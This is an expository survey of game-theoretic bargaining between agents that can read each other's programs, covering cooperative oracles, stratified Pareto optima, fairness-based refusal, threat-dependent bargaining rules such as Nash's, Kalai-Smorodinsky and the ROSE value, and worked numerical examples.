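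A program called NicerBot solves the problem without a special oracle. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its partner's probability of cooperating. If two NicerBots cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, then *p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q* and *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1. But against a partner that always defects, NicerBot still cooperates with probability ε and loses ε on average. The researchers had been looking for a program that always cooperates with its copies and never loses even this much, or for a proof that none exists. With a cooperative oracle, the program can copy its partner without ever cooperating outright, because the oracle selects mutual cooperation.

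### The bystander problem

Selecting a Pareto-optimal outcome stops working when the game includes a player who wants the others to fail. The follow-up post in *Cooperative Oracles* adds a third player to the earlier game in which two players each refuse to cooperate more than the other. The third player has no actions, and its payoff is *U*₃ = −*U*₁ − *U*₂. It can't refuse anything, so its acceptable set contains every outcome, and the mutually acceptable outcomes are still those with *p* = *q*.

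Mutual defection now gives (0, 0, 0) and mutual cooperation gives (1, 1, −2). Moving from defection to cooperation is no longer a Pareto improvement, because the bystander loses. The three payoffs always add up to 0, so any change that helps one player hurts another. Every acceptable outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, and the procedure may pick mutual defection.

For two known agents, the obvious remedy seems to be leaving the bystander out. This is harder for an oracle that serves all possible programs. For every program with a utility function, another has the opposite utility function, so every outcome is Pareto optimal for the population as a whole.

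Garrabrant's answer is to count only the players on whom a player depends. Each player lists the players whose actions can affect its payoff or its judgement of what is acceptable. Dependence carries over, so a player also depends on everyone that those players depend on. A change is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a given player if it meets three conditions:

- That player gains.
- Nobody on whom that player depends loses.
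- The only players who change their strategies are those who depend on that player.

An outcome is *stratified Pareto optimal* if no player has such an improvement available within the mutually acceptable set. In the example, the two players depend on each other and the bystander depends on both, but neither depends on the bystander. The bystander's loss therefore doesn't count, and moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a stratified improvement for player 1. The only stratified Pareto optimal outcome is *p* = *q* = 1.

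With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. The proof constructs one by starting with a group whose members depend on each other and on nobody else, choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome for that group, fixing the group's strategies, and then moving on to the players who depend on it. Here the two players in the dilemma settle first, and the bystander then has nothing to decide.

The definition fails if the bystander gains even a trivial power. One commenter let it choose which of the two players receives an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. All three players then depend on each other, the payoffs still add up to 0, and mutual defection becomes optimal again. Garrabrant agreed that this was a defect and said that his group had not found a better notion of dependence. Another commenter, on a copy of *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed measuring dependence by how far one player's choice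 can move another's payoff. Player 2 can move player 1's payoff by 2 and the bystander can move it by only 10⁻¹⁰, so the measure clearly distinguishes them. It doesn't settle whether player 1 depends on a bystander that can move the payoff by 0.5.

A third suggestion was to require that no group of players can gain by acting together, whatever the others do. A reply pointed out that this amounts to requiring an outcome in the core. The core can be empty, as in the game where three players nominate a winner for $300, so this standard would not guarantee that such an outcome exists. Garrabrant's theorem does guarantee an outcome for three or more players, because it requires only that each player individually accept it. In a three-player game, two players may still be able to do better by leaving the third out.

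### Infinitely many players

An oracle for all programs must handle infinitely many players, and then even stratified optima may not exist. Garrabrant imagines a line of players that is infinite in both directions. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as high as possible. A player accepts an outcome only if its number is half of its predecessor's, unless the predecessor chose 0, in which case it accepts any number.

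In every mutually acceptable outcome, either all the numbers are 0 or they halve from the first positive number onward. A player earlier in the line, whose predecessors all chose 0, could always choose 1 instead and start the halving there. That player would gain and its predecessors would be unaffected, so every such outcome can be improved.

Garrabrant therefore also accepts outcomes that are limits of optimal ones, and proves that such an outcome always exists. In the example, the further back the halving starts, the closer any given player's number gets to 0, so the limit is 0 for everyone. Garrabrant considers this the most one could hope for, given that the players respond continuously to each other. This standard of efficiency is very weak, since many outcomes would be better for some of these players and worse for none. The problem doesn't arise if the line has a first player, so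 it doesn't affect a bargain between two agents.

### What became of the programme

An oracle that picks the outcome is a mathematical convenience, and real agents would have to find the outcome themselves. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for this that circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It divides the space of outcomes into small cells, which the players rule out, starting with those they like least. Each player must keep an acceptable response to everything the others might do, so it can't on its own rule out every cell it dislikes. The players therefore also take over responsibility for cells that others have already ruled out. The post proves that this can always continue until one cell is left, and that no other cell is a Pareto improvement on it when cells are compared by the payoffs at their midpoints.

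A commenter found that comparing midpoints can miss a Pareto improvement. Suppose the last cell gives three players (2, 2, 3), and another cell's midpoint gives (100, 100, 2.9999999). That midpoint isn't a Pareto improvement, because the third player loses a tiny amount, but the cell may lie right next to an outcome of (100, 100, 3), which would be a Pareto improvement. Using smaller cells doesn't guarantee a better result. The weaker goal proposed in reply is to find an outcome that no other outcome improves on by more than a small margin for everyone. This goal is more robust to small errors, but (2, 2, 3) would still meet it, because the third player has nothing to gain.

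Garrabrant planned five posts. According to the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles*, the last two would define cooperative oracles and prove that they exist, and discuss other notions of dependence. He stopped after the posts on bargaining and stratified optima because a co-author was turning the work into a formal paper. About three years later, DiGiovanni asked whether the paper had appeared. Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject and pointed to a post by Diffractor, who had continued the work. Reflective oracles are still in use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them so that players can reason consistently about each other's strategies.

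The introduction presents the approach as a way to turn a group's problem into an individual one. Each player states what it finds acceptable and the oracle determines the outcome, so the players don't have to agree on a method for dividing the gains. Garrabrant adds that how a player should define what is fair to it remains wide open. In the second example, most of the loss comes from how the players define fairness, since they would have reached (1, 1) if both had considered it fair.

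## Is it irrational to leave value unclaimed?

Two agents whose descending lists meet at (10, 11) can both see that (11, 12) is feasible and better for each of them. They can verify each other's programs, so a bluff or a broken promise can't explain why they miss it, and each seems to be giving up a unit of value for no reason.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) makes a stricter version of the objection. It treats efficiency as "indispensable as an axiom" when agents can renegotiate, because rational players won't agree to a procedure if they know in advance that they might abandon its result for something better. If that is right, the lists can't really produce (10, 11), because both agents would know from the start that they would improve on that deal once they reached it.

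The power to make commitments doesn't necessarily prevent nearly efficient outcomes. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies bargaining over many periods, with a chance to renegotiate at the start of each period before anyone commits. It proves that some equilibria approach full efficiency and also survive renegotiation in the limit, but not that players will choose one of them.

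### Why no frontier deal satisfies both agents

The main reply to the objection is a short proof. Let agent 1's fair point be (*a*₁, *a*₂) and agent 2's be (*b*₁, *b*₂). Both are on the frontier, and each favours its owner, so *a*₁ > *b*₁ and *b*₂ > *a*₂. Each agent refuses any outcome that gives it less, and the other agent more, than its own fair point does. Now take any outcome (*x*₁, *x*₂) on the frontier.

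1. Suppose *x*₁ is less than *a*₁. Then *x*₂ must be more than *a*₂, because otherwise agent 1's fair point would be better for agent 1 and no worse for agent 2, and (*x*₁, *x*₂) wouldn't be on the frontier. Agent 1 therefore refuses.
2. Suppose instead that *x*₁ is at least *a*₁, and so more than *b*₁. Then *x*₂ must be less than *b*₂, because otherwise (*x*₁, *x*₂) would improve on agent 2's fair point, which is itself on the frontier. Agent 2 therefore refuses.

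One of these cases always holds, so no outcome on the frontier is acceptable to both agents. In the four-round game, agent 1's fair point is (12, 12) and agent 2's is (10.5, 13), and both agents refuse every frontier outcome strictly between the two points. At (11.25, 12.5), for instance, agent 1 refuses because it gets less than 12 while agent 2 gets more than 12, and agent 2 refuses because it gets less than 13 while agent 1 gets more than 10.5.

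The proof holds however intelligent the agents are and however well they can read each other. Lotteries don't remove the conflict, since the feasible set already includes them. It disappears only if the agents' fair points coincide or each agent's idea of fairness favours the other. Otherwise the agents have to give up either efficiency or their protection against exploitation.

A critic could answer that the agents should give up the protection. A rule that keeps them from every efficient deal is not obviously good, and the proof doesn't show that it is. Whether it is good depends on what the agents could use instead.

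### Tossing a coin between the two fair points

The obvious compromise is a coin toss between (12, 12) and (10.5, 13). The expected payoffs are (11.25, 12.5), which is on the frontier because 2 × 11.25 + 3 × 12.5 = 60. Compared with (10, 11), agent 1 gains 1.25 on average and agent 2 gains 1.5.

But the toss rewards agent 2 for claiming more, because each extra unit it claims brings it half a unit. Agent 2 would get 12 if it shared agent 1's idea of fairness, and it gets 12.5 by claiming 13. If it claims (9, 14), the toss gives (10.5, 13), and if it claims (8, 14⅔), the toss gives (10, 13⅓).

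Weighting the coin against agent 2 reduces its gain from exaggerating but doesn't eliminate it. If the coin selects agent 2's point one time in ten, each extra unit agent 2 claims still brings it a tenth of a unit on average. The incentive disappears only if the coin never selects agent 2's point, and then the outcome is always (12, 12), which agent 2 refuses.

Agent 1 can exaggerate too. If both agents claim as much as they can, the coin toss is between (8, 14⅔) and (14⅔, 8), and each agent expects 11⅓. Both would do better at (12, 12). The frontier bends at that point, so a toss between claims on opposite sides of the bend gives expected payoffs inside the frontier. The coin toss was recommended for its efficiency, but it may lose that advantage once the agents adjust their claims to it.

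### Improving a deal after agreeing on it

The agents' programs might instead find the deal where their lists meet, then improve it by multiplying both agents' gains over (8, 8) by the same factor, just large enough to reach the frontier. At (10, 11) the gains are 2 and 3, and the factor is 20/13, so the final deal is about (11.08, 12.62).

| Agent 2's claimed fair point | Deal where the lists meet | Deal after the improvement |
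|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| (11.25, 12.5) | (11, 11.5) | (11.64, 12.24) |
| (10.5, 13) | (10, 11) | (11.08, 12.62) |
| (9.75, 13.5) | (9, 10.5) | (10.11, 13.26) |
| (9, 14) | (8, 10) | (8, 14.67) |

With the lists alone, agent 2's payoff falls from 12 to 10 as its claim grows. With the improvement, the payoff rises from 12 to 14.67, and the largest claim leaves agent 1 with nothing. Each improvement helps both agents, or at least harms neither, when they make it, but expecting it turns the penalty for a larger claim into a reward. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, compares a similar problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents that expect to soften the effects of a failed negotiation may start with higher demands.

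This answers the argument that rational players would always renegotiate. Agents that can bind themselves to a deal can also bind themselves not to reopen it, and the table gives agent 1 a reason to do so. The argument depends on agents being able to make binding commitments, so it would be inconsistent to rule this one out. But not all renegotiation is harmful. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes strategies that limit the damage from failed bargaining and that each agent plausibly has its own reason to use.

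It seems reasonable to give more to a person with a better alternative, but insisting on efficiency can make this impossible when the alternative is private. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the first may have an offer of $4 from somebody else, which the second can't check. If a rule pays the first person $7 for claiming to have the offer and $5 otherwise, they will claim to have it either way. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* calls efficiency indispensable, but shows that when the frontier is a straight line, as it is here, an efficient solution can't respond to such private differences at all.

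A wasteful rule can make it believable when someone claims to have a $4 offer elsewhere. The rule could pay $7 to anyone who claims the offer but cancel the deal two times in seven. A liar would then expect 5/7 × $7 = $5, the same as from telling the truth. Someone who really has the offer would expect about $6.14, because they can still take the $4 if the deal is cancelled. The cancelled deals are a pure loss, but without them nobody could believe the claim.

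### Judging a deal and judging a policy

DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards that the objection conflates. A strategy is optimal *ex post* if it was the best choice given what the others did, and optimal *ex ante* if it was the best choice given what the agent knew when it chose. Conflict always looks foolish afterwards, since all sides could have had the same settlement without the losses, but each side's strategy may still have been optimal *ex ante*.

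Agent 1's choice between the lists and the coin toss shows the difference. Suppose it is willing to toss a coin over any claim that leaves it at least 8. A sincere partner claims (10.5, 13), and agent 1 expects 11.25. An opportunist that has read agent 1's program claims (8, 14⅔), and agent 1 expects 10. The list works like insurance. It looks wasteful when the partner is sincere, because agent 1 gets only 10, but against the opportunist agent 1 gets 12. The toss is better on average only if more than about 62% of partners are sincere.

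The philosopher David Gauthier defended a related view of rational action. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will ripen next week and the other's in two weeks, and both do better if they harvest together. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. If his neighbour knows that he would therefore refuse, the neighbour won't help, and each harvests alone.

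Gauthier concludes that the first farmer is reasoning badly. The farmer can't sincerely promise to help while intending not to, so the best course he can choose is to promise and keep the promise. He should judge the later act as part of that course, not by what he gains from it at the time.

One can accept Gauthier's argument about promises and still doubt that it covers refusing unfair deals, even though the same reasoning seems to apply. A farmer who keeps his promise has already received help and is still better off than if he had harvested alone. An agent that refuses (10.5, 13) and gets 8 has received nothing from this partner in return. Its policy failed to deter the demand, and refusing leaves it 2.5 units worse off than accepting. *Devil's bargains and the real world* describes this as the paradox of deterrence, in which really intending to retaliate may be the best way to prevent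 a harm, even though retaliating would only cause further, useless harm. The case for refusal has to rest on what the policy gains with other partners, or would have gained with this one had it reasoned differently.

### Would the agent really refuse?

Classical game theory gives another reason to dismiss these refusals. Suppose the proposer in an Ultimatum Game offers one cent out of $100. A cent is better than nothing, so a responder that considers only its current options should accept. It may announce that it will refuse anything below $50, but the proposer has no reason to believe it, because carrying out the threat would hurt the responder.

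In Yudkowsky's more familiar example, a used car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who insists on paying $5,300 would keep $2,700 of it. If the seller can't convince the buyer that they would refuse, the buyer has no reason to offer more.

In a program game, the proposer reads the responder's program before making an offer, so a refusal of low offers is as believable as the threat to wreck was. A proposer that would offer one cent to a program that accepts anything will offer $50 to a program that refuses anything less.

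An agent doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse a low offer. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose whatever will cause the best results, and choosing a tough program causes the proposer to make a better offer. DiGiovanni makes the same point about conditional commitments in general, noting that programs read each other by ordinary cause and effect.

The theories differ when an agent had no chance to choose its program in advance. Suppose the proposer studied the responder's reasoning last week, used it to decide on an offer of one cent, and is now waiting for an answer. A causal agent accepts because it can no longer change the offer. An evidential agent, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, also accepts, because it has already seen the offer and refusing is no longer evidence of a better one. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that would have served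 it best before it saw the offer. It refuses, because the proposer was predicting that policy when it chose the offer.

Updateless reasoning can also support greed. According to Yudkowsky, an updateless responder in the $10 game would get $9 from a causal or evidential proposer. The responder looks first for a policy that provably gets it $10, then for one that provably gets it $9, and finds that refusing anything less than $9 works. The proposer foresees this and offers $9. Two updateless agents can both try to hold out for $9. Verification therefore makes a refusal credible whether or not the demand behind it is fair, so the agents still need a standard for what to refuse.

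People's behaviour in experiments fits the idea that refusals follow a policy. In the results that Yudkowsky cites, 85% of proposers offer at least $4 of the $10, although a responder who only looks ahead should accept any positive amount. Responders are also far more willing to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more, in which case refusing could not have led to a better offer. If people simply disliked unequal shares, the cap should have made no difference. The participants couldn't read each other's minds, though, so the experiments are only loosely related to agents that can.

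### How much the agents lose

The loss still remains when both agents are sincere. At (10, 11) they gain 2 and 3 over mutual defection. They could have gained about 3.08 and 4.62 on the frontier, in the same ratio, so each gets 65% of its possible gain. This measure works on any utility scale because it compares each agent's gain only with that agent's own possible gain.

Agents that refuse to be exploited cannot avoid some of the loss. Their best possible outcome is Armstrong's (10.5, 12), which gives them 85% of the available gains. The disagreement therefore accounts for 15 percentage points of the loss, and the penalty built into the lists for the other 20.

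Both parts grow with the distance between the fair points. If agent 2 sincerely believes in (9, 14), Armstrong's rule delivers 70% of the gains and the lists deliver 30%. A commenter on *How to Give in to Threats* thought that refusing at random wastes little in the Ultimatum Game, where most ideas of fairness are close together. The commenter warned that in more complicated negotiations it could be almost as bad as never giving in, unless agents revise their ideas of fairness when others keep refusing their offers. But an agent that revises its ideas too readily may become exploitable again.

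Disagreement can also be much worse than a missed gain. In Samin's game of Chicken, a driver facing someone who won't swerve refuses to give way about 3% of the time, which is enough to cut the other driver's average payoff from 5 to 2. The formula lowers the refusal rate when a crash would be worse for the other driver, so that driver's average loss stays at 3. It doesn't adjust for what the refusing driver would lose. If the refusing driver would lose 100 in a crash, these refusals lower its average payoff by about 2.8 compared with always swerving. If it would lose 1,000 while the other driver would still lose 100, they lower it by about 28.5.

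*Bargaining and Destructive Power* observes that most bargaining models let a bargainer hurt the other side only by withholding a deal. Real bargainers often destroy part of what they are bargaining over, and some resort to violence. This destruction makes some outcomes infeasible, and a later agreement can't restore them.

In an extreme example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor, and one triggers a doomsday device because their demands are incompatible. The objection to waste is most convincing here, because an agent can justify a wasteful refusal by what its policy gains with other partners, but after a catastrophe there may be no other partners. The agent can still argue that its policy made the catastrophe unlikely, but only if the partner read the policy and responded to it.

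### Giving the surplus to a third agent

A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposed a way to resist exploitation without wasting value. If Alice and Bob disagree about what is fair, Alice gets what Bob considers fair for her, Bob gets what Alice considers fair for him, and a third agent, Charlie, gets the rest.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 to divide. Alice thinks $5 each is fair, while Bob thinks Alice should get $4 and he should get $6. Alice gets $4, Bob gets $5 and Charlie gets the remaining $1. This outcome is on the frontier for the three of them, since nobody could get more without someone else getting less. It doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns only two agents, so that Charlie's dollar is treated as waste. As under Armstrong's rule, Bob gains nothing by exaggerating.

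The three have a reason to join such an arrangement before they know who will quarrel. If each pair has one such dispute, each of the three receives the spare dollar once, and together they lose nothing. The arrangement requires a surplus that somebody else can use. In the four-round game, a round of mutual defection produces no such surplus, so the agents would first have to produce something they could pass on.

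*Mechanism design*, the study of rules that give people an incentive to behave as the designer wants, uses a similar device. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) describes a scheme in which agents pay fines to other agents for certain misleading reports. An agent that could profit from a fine by withholding support for someone else's report would no longer report reliably. With at least three agents, the scheme can send the money to an agent without that incentive, so it needs no outside funds and destroys no money.

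The proposal's first weakness is bribery. If Bob claims that $7 is his fair share, Alice gets $3, Bob still gets $5 and Charlie gets $2. Bob's exaggeration gains Charlie a dollar, and Charlie can secretly pay him 50 cents for it. The commenter suggested paying agents slightly less when they disagree, so that a bribe that is hard to hide would bring no profit. This is another fairness penalty, although Charlie now receives the money. If bribes are easy to hide, the commenter would add more agents. If a hundred agents shared the surplus, each would gain only a cent from Bob's extra claim, and Bob would need secret deals with dozens of them to earn his 50 cents. If the agents could read each other's programs, Alice could spot a bribe more easily, but Bob could also trust Charlie to pay it.

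The other weakness is that Charlie must have no part in the deal. If Alice, Bob and Charlie are all dividing the $10, they need a fourth agent to take the surplus, and if that agent is also a party to the deal, they need a fifth. The commenter conceded that the idea fails when everyone has to make a deal together, because nobody is left to receive what they can't agree on.

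## Could a shared rule for dividing gains keep agents on the frontier?

Most of the losses described so far arise because the two agents have different fair points. Two agents that apply the same rule to the same game will have the same fair point, so a shared rule would supply the fair outcome that Yudkowsky took as given. Game theorists have proposed several such rules, but getting both agents to use the same one is difficult.

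### Two rules for choosing a deal

The best-known rule comes from Nash. If (*d*₁, *d*₂) is the disagreement point, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over it,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Bill and Jack gain nothing without a trade. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If Bill keeps the ball, he gains 14 and Jack gains 4, which lowers the product to 56.

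In the four-round game, the disagreement point is (8, 8). The product of the agents' gains over that point is 1 × 6 = 6 at (9, 14), 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 at (10.5, 13) and 4 × 4 = 16 at (12, 12). If agent 1's gain is *x*, the product along the edge from (9, 14) to (12, 12) is *x*(20 − 2*x*)/3. This formula peaks at *x* = 5, but the edge ends at *x* = 4, so the product is highest at (12, 12). The other edge is the mirror image, so the Nash solution is (12, 12).

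Doubling one agent's utilities doubles every product, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the outcome. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must be on the frontier, must not depend on the utility scales, and must treat the agents alike if the game does. Removing options the agents wouldn't have chosen must also leave the outcome unchanged, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

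The last condition is the controversial one. An agent might reasonably offer to give up its greediest options if its partner does the same, but under Nash's rule such options can add nothing to its bargaining power. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the condition in 1975. Their rule starts from the most that each agent could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the frontier outcome at which the agents' gains are in the same ratio as these largest possible gains.

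In the four-round game, each agent could gain at most 6⅔, so the ratio is one to one and the solution is again (12, 12). Suppose agent 2 loses the ability to defect in a round where agent 1 cooperates. The part of the frontier where agent 2 gets more than agent 1 disappears, leaving the edge from (12, 12) down to (20, 0). Nash's rule still selects (12, 12). Agent 1 could still gain up to 6⅔ but agent 2 only 4, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (12.76, 10.86). Agent 1 now has a reason to favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and agent 2 has a reason to favour Nash's.

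### Threats that nobody carries out

Both rules start from a disagreement point, and agents may be able to change it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to cover this. Each agent first commits to a threat, the strategy it will follow if they don't reach a deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the agents then settle on the Nash solution for that point, so each agent chooses its threat with the final division in mind.

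Suppose agent 2 in the original four-round game can also burn one unit of agent 1's payoff in each round without reducing its own. Agent 2 threatens to defect and burn in every round, and agent 1 threatens to defect in every round. The disagreement point is now (4, 8). At (12, 12) the product of the gains is 8 × 4 = 32, but at (11, 12⅔) it is 7 × 4⅔ = 32⅔, which is the highest available. The outcome is still on the frontier and agent 2 never burns anything, but the threat raises agent 2's payoff by two-thirds of a unit and lowers agent 1's by one.

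Neither agent can do better with another threat. If agent 1 threatened to cooperate in some rounds, it would lower its own disagreement payoff and raise agent 2's. If agent 2 threatened to burn less, the division would move back towards (12, 12). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also favors agent 2. From the same disagreement point, it gives about (10.05, 13.30), which is worse for agent 1 than the division under Nash's rule.

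The theory requires agents that can commit to their threats, as programs can, and a reason for them to settle on the Nash solution afterwards. In an earlier version, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) develops a suggestion about selecting an equilibrium that Nash made but didn't pursue, and extends the reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing the threats is much less of a problem.

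### The cooperative-competitive value

If the agents can pay each other money, and each cares only about how much it ends up with, there is a simpler formula. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split any two-player game into a cooperative part, where both players seek the largest combined payoff, and a competitive part, where each tries to outdo the other by as much as possible. The competitive part is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and von Neumann had shown that every finite zero-sum game has a definite value when both play well.

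Let *M* be the largest possible total, *u*₁ + *u*₂, and let *V* be the value to player 1 of the zero-sum game in which it receives *u*₁ − *u*₂. The *cooperative-competitive value* gives

player 1: ½*M* + ½*V*

player 2: ½*M* − ½*V*.

In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they will buy 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

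| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

The vendors earn the largest total, $240, when vendor 1 goes to the airport and vendor 2 goes to the beach. Half of that is $120. In the zero-sum game, vendor 2 does best at the beach whatever vendor 1 does. Vendor 1 then earns $160 less than vendor 2 if it goes to the airport but only $50 less if it goes to the beach, so *V* is −$50. The formula gives vendor 1 $95 and vendor 2 $145. To reach this division, vendor 1 goes to the airport, earns $40 and receives $55 from vendor 2.

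Nash's theory of threats gives the same answer. Both vendors threaten to go to the beach, where they would earn $50 and $100. Cooperating adds $90 to their total, which they split equally. Kalai and Kalai point out that for two players who can pay each other and know the whole game, all the main theories with variable threats agree, including those of Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. They also prove that their value is the only one that satisfies six axioms, among them efficiency and the principle that gaining an extra action never hurts a player.

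The formula also works when players have private information, provided they can check the facts afterwards. Suppose customers at the beach will buy 200 hot dogs if the day is sunny and none if it is cloudy, each with probability ½, and only vendor 1 knows the forecast. If the vendors share that knowledge, the most they can expect to earn together rises from $240 to $260. The full $20 increase goes to vendor 1, who supplied the forecast, bringing that vendor's value to $115 while vendor 2's stays at $145.

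### Paying an agent for the power to do harm

In the original game, both vendors would go to the beach anyway if talks failed, so neither threatens to do something just to hurt the other. Now suppose vendor 2 can also spoil $30 worth of vendor 1's stock at no cost to itself. Vendor 1's disagreement payoff falls to $20, while vendor 2's stays at $100. Cooperation now adds $120, and the division becomes $80 and $160. Vendor 2 has gained $15, half the damage it could do, without spoiling any stock. The threat would be useful even if carrying it out cost vendor 2 $10, because vendor 1 would still lose more.

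Diffractor's main complaint against the rule, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, is that it rewards agents for being able to hurt each other. In one example, a player has an option that it doesn't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Merely having this option earns its owner $500. If everyone adopts the rule, everyone has a reason to develop nastier ways to hurt others. The agents stay on the frontier in each bargain, but the rule doesn't count the loss from what they spend on acquiring threats.

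Ignoring the disagreement point would make threats useless, but a 2009 LessWrong discussion shows why that doesn't work. cousin_it, who also wrote *Freaky Fairness*, tried to define a fair outcome from the shape of the frontier alone. The rule weights each player's utility in inverse proportion to the range of payoffs that player could receive on the frontier, then selects the outcome with the highest weighted total. In the four-round game both ranges run from 0 to 20, so the weights are equal and the rule selects (12, 12). But it can't single out a division in even the simplest problem, dividing a dollar, because every division has the same weighted total.

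Wei Dai raised a worse problem. Suppose agent 1 gains an option that gives it 13 and agent 2 only 5, whatever agent 2 does. This outcome is inside the frontier, so the frontier doesn't change and the rule still selects (12, 12). But agent 1 won't accept 12 when it can get 13 without a deal. The same objection applies to any rule that depends only on the frontier. cousin_it called it "pretty conclusive" and gave up the approach. A workable rule has to take some account of what agents can get without a deal, which raises the question of which alternatives should count.

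Diffractor addresses this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* by counting only threats that an agent would want to carry out after talks failed. The disagreement point would be an equilibrium, preferably a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. If spoiling the stock costs vendor 2 even a cent, vendor 2 wouldn't do it after talks failed. The disagreement point would then be $50 and $100, and the vendors would again arrive at $95 and $145.

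This version drops the axiom that an extra action never hurts. Diffractor defends dropping it with the game of Chicken. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

Many games have several equilibria, and agents may want different ones as the disagreement point. In Chicken, each driver would prefer the equilibrium in which the other swerves. One commenter also doubted that harsh threats should be excluded. An agent that is free to choose its whole policy can choose one that carries out a harsh threat, and if that policy brings better deals, it isn't obvious why the agent should give it up. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what happens when bargaining fails, but agents that always reach agreement would never find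 out what that is.

### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a more developed alternative, the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines that a coin toss gives one player the initiative. That player commits to a strategy and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total. The most that player 1 can keep in this way is

*S*₁ = max over *s*₁ of [ max over *s*₂ of (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max over *s*₂ of *u*₂ ].

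The first term inside the brackets is the largest total available once player 1 has committed to *s*₁. The second is what player 2 could get by looking after itself, which is what player 1 has to match. *S*₂ is the same quantity with the roles exchanged. The player without the initiative then proposes the best outcome of the whole game, guarantees the other player the amount it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. Averaging over the coin toss gives player 1

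½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

and player 2 receives the remainder of *M*.

If vendor 1 has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 by going there too, so vendor 1 offers it $20 to go to the airport, where it would earn $80. That would leave vendor 1 with $80. Vendor 2 then makes a counteroffer that is better for itself, in which vendor 1 goes to the airport and still gets $80, while vendor 2 takes the beach and keeps $160. If vendor 2 has the initiative, it commits to the beach and pays vendor 1 $10 to stay at the airport. Vendor 1 ends up with $50, the same as it could have made at the beach, and vendor 2 with $190. Averaged over the two cases, vendor 1 gets $65 and vendor 2 gets $175.

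Suppose vendor 2 can again spoil $30 of stock. If it does so whatever vendor 1 does, the total and the amount it has to pay vendor 1 both fall by $30, so it extracts no more than before. The division remains $65 and $175. Diffractor proves more generally that the ROSE value doesn't change if every player gains the ability to destroy others' payoffs at no cost, alongside any other action. Under the ROSE value, a player also never gets less than it could guarantee itself.

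The rule is safe from this kind of threat but not necessarily generous to the weaker side. Vendor 1 gets $65, less than the $80 it would get under the cooperative-competitive value even with its stock under threat. One commenter objected that a rule that doesn't reward an agent for being able to harm others may not reward it for being able to help them either. In the commenter's example, a baker has already made a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. The baker gains nothing from either, so a customer who wants the loaf has to pay only a cent. The commenter suggested that the two agree before the baking, when the baker could still save the $1 cost of the ingredients, so the price would be $1.01.

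The protection is also incomplete, as Diffractor acknowledged. Suppose vendor 2 threatens to spoil the stock only if vendor 1 comes to the beach. Going there would leave vendor 1 with $20, so vendor 1 would rather earn $40 at the airport, and vendor 2 no longer has to pay it to stay away. Vendor 2 now gets $200 when it has the initiative, and the averages change to $60 and $180. A threat to spoil $1,000 of stock would bring vendor 2 no more, so the reward no longer grows with the harm. But vendor 2 still gains by threatening, and a program that can read its partner can easily make its threats conditional.

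Without money, the rule may select more than one outcome. If the agents in the four-round game must either agree on a deal or take (8, 8), the three ROSE outcomes are (12, 12), (11⅓, 12 4⁄9) and (12 4⁄9, 11⅓). All of them are at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin for the right to dictate the deal, which would give each an average of 11⅓, but each agent prefers the one that gives it 12 4⁄9. Diffractor hadn't proved that a ROSE outcome always exists in games without payments.

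### When reasonable rules disagree

Agents could therefore adopt any of several rules for dividing gains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two agents follow different ones. In its simplest game, two players get (4, 1) if both choose one option, (2, 2) if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ.

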